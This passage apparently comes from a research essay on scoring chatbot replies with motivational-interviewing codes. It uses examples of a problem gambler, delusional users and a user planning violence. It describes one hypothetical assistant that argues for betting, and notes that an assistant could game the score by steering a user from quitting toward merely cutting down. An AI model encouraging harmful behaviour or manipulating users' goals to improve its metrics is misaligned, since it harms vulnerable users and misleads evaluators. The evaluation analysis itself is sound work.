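Under the last row, the reply would count as two-thirds MI-consistent, although a MITI rater would give it a very low score on softening sustain talk. Most of the other schemes identify the problem more directly. But Moore and colleagues' user codes would not apply to either of the gambler's messages, which contain no delusion, romance or talk of violence. Only the client codes record that the gambler was thinking of stopping and now plans to bet.

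The assistant could instead have answered, "Losing £600 has you thinking about stopping. What would Saturday be like without a bet?" and the user could have replied, "Boring. It's the only thing I look forward to all week." An evaluator using the audit codes would find little wrong with the assistant's answer, but percent change talk would again fall to zero. Coding only the user's talk would therefore give the two assistants equal ratings. Coding the assistants' replies as well would show that the first argued for betting, while the second asked a fair question that the user answered honestly.

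Neither kind of code shows whether the first assistant caused the £200 bet, since the user may already have been thinking about Saturday's match before opening the chat. A randomised trial that recorded how much gamblers bet could help, but it should compare two replies that both seem safe, because nobody should encourage problem gamblers to bet for an experiment.

### Where change talk and sustain talk fit badly

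The change talk and sustain talk codes fit the gambling example because the user raised the possibility of stopping. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor and client agree on a target during a stage called focusing. The counselling prompt from Jha and colleagues places this stage after the two have built some rapport. A general-purpose chatbot has no such stage, and its users often want something else, such as help with a letter.

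The *Science* study shows how hard it can be to choose a target behaviour after a conversation has taken place. In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had already decided who was in the wrong, so "make amends" was a defensible target. But in the live chats, people described their own conflicts and nobody heard the other side, so some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. For those people, a growing belief that they were right could be an improvement. A cautious evaluator would code only conversations in which the user states the goal or the danger is obvious.

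Another reason delusions are a poor fit is that MI codes apply to talk about behaviour. "The chatbot is conscious" is a belief, so a coder would usually have to call it neutral. An evaluator could instead code talk about a related behaviour. One participant in the chat-log study decided to notify space agencies about a supposed way of seeing into the future. Talk for and against contacting them would be easy to code. The Dutch study of antipsychotic medication used the same approach with patients who had psychotic disorders. But a user might agree not to contact anyone and still believe the delusion just as strongly.

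Clinicians also define delusions as beliefs that hold firm against contrary evidence, whereas MI suits people who are ambivalent. Another reviewer of SIM-VAIL pointed out that therapists who treat psychosis often acknowledge the distress and work on what drives it, rather than challenge the belief itself. The user's next message might therefore show no doubt even after a good reply, and a low score would underrate that reply.

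Percent change talk can mislead when a user plans to hurt someone else, because it counts every statement equally. If a user gives nine reasons not to confront a former partner and then writes, "I'm driving over there tonight," percent change talk is 90%, but the last statement matters more than the other nine. Violent messages are also too rare to noticeably change an average. Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 among nearly 400,000 messages, in logs from people who had come to harm. The commitment and taking-steps codes could still be used to flag dangerous messages, provided that a person reads every message flagged. MI's respect for the client's freedom to choose is inappropriate here, since the potential victim has no say in the conversation.

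The last difficulty is that some users want to cut down but not stop. Suppose the gambler writes, "I'll keep it to £20 a week. I don't want to give it up completely. Losing £600 scared me." If the target is "stop betting", a strict coder would record a commitment to carry on, a desire to carry on and a reason to change, for a score of 33%. If the target is "bet less", the first statement becomes a commitment to change, the second is neutral and the score is 100%. An assistant that helped the user settle on the £20 limit would therefore look harmful if the target were stopping, but excellent if it were betting less.

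The user's own goal seems the fairest default target for coding change talk and sustain talk. But if the target can change during the conversation, an assistant could persuade someone who wanted to stop to only cut down, and its score would improve. The evaluator should therefore set the target from what the user says before the assistant's first reply, and record any later change of goal as a separate result.
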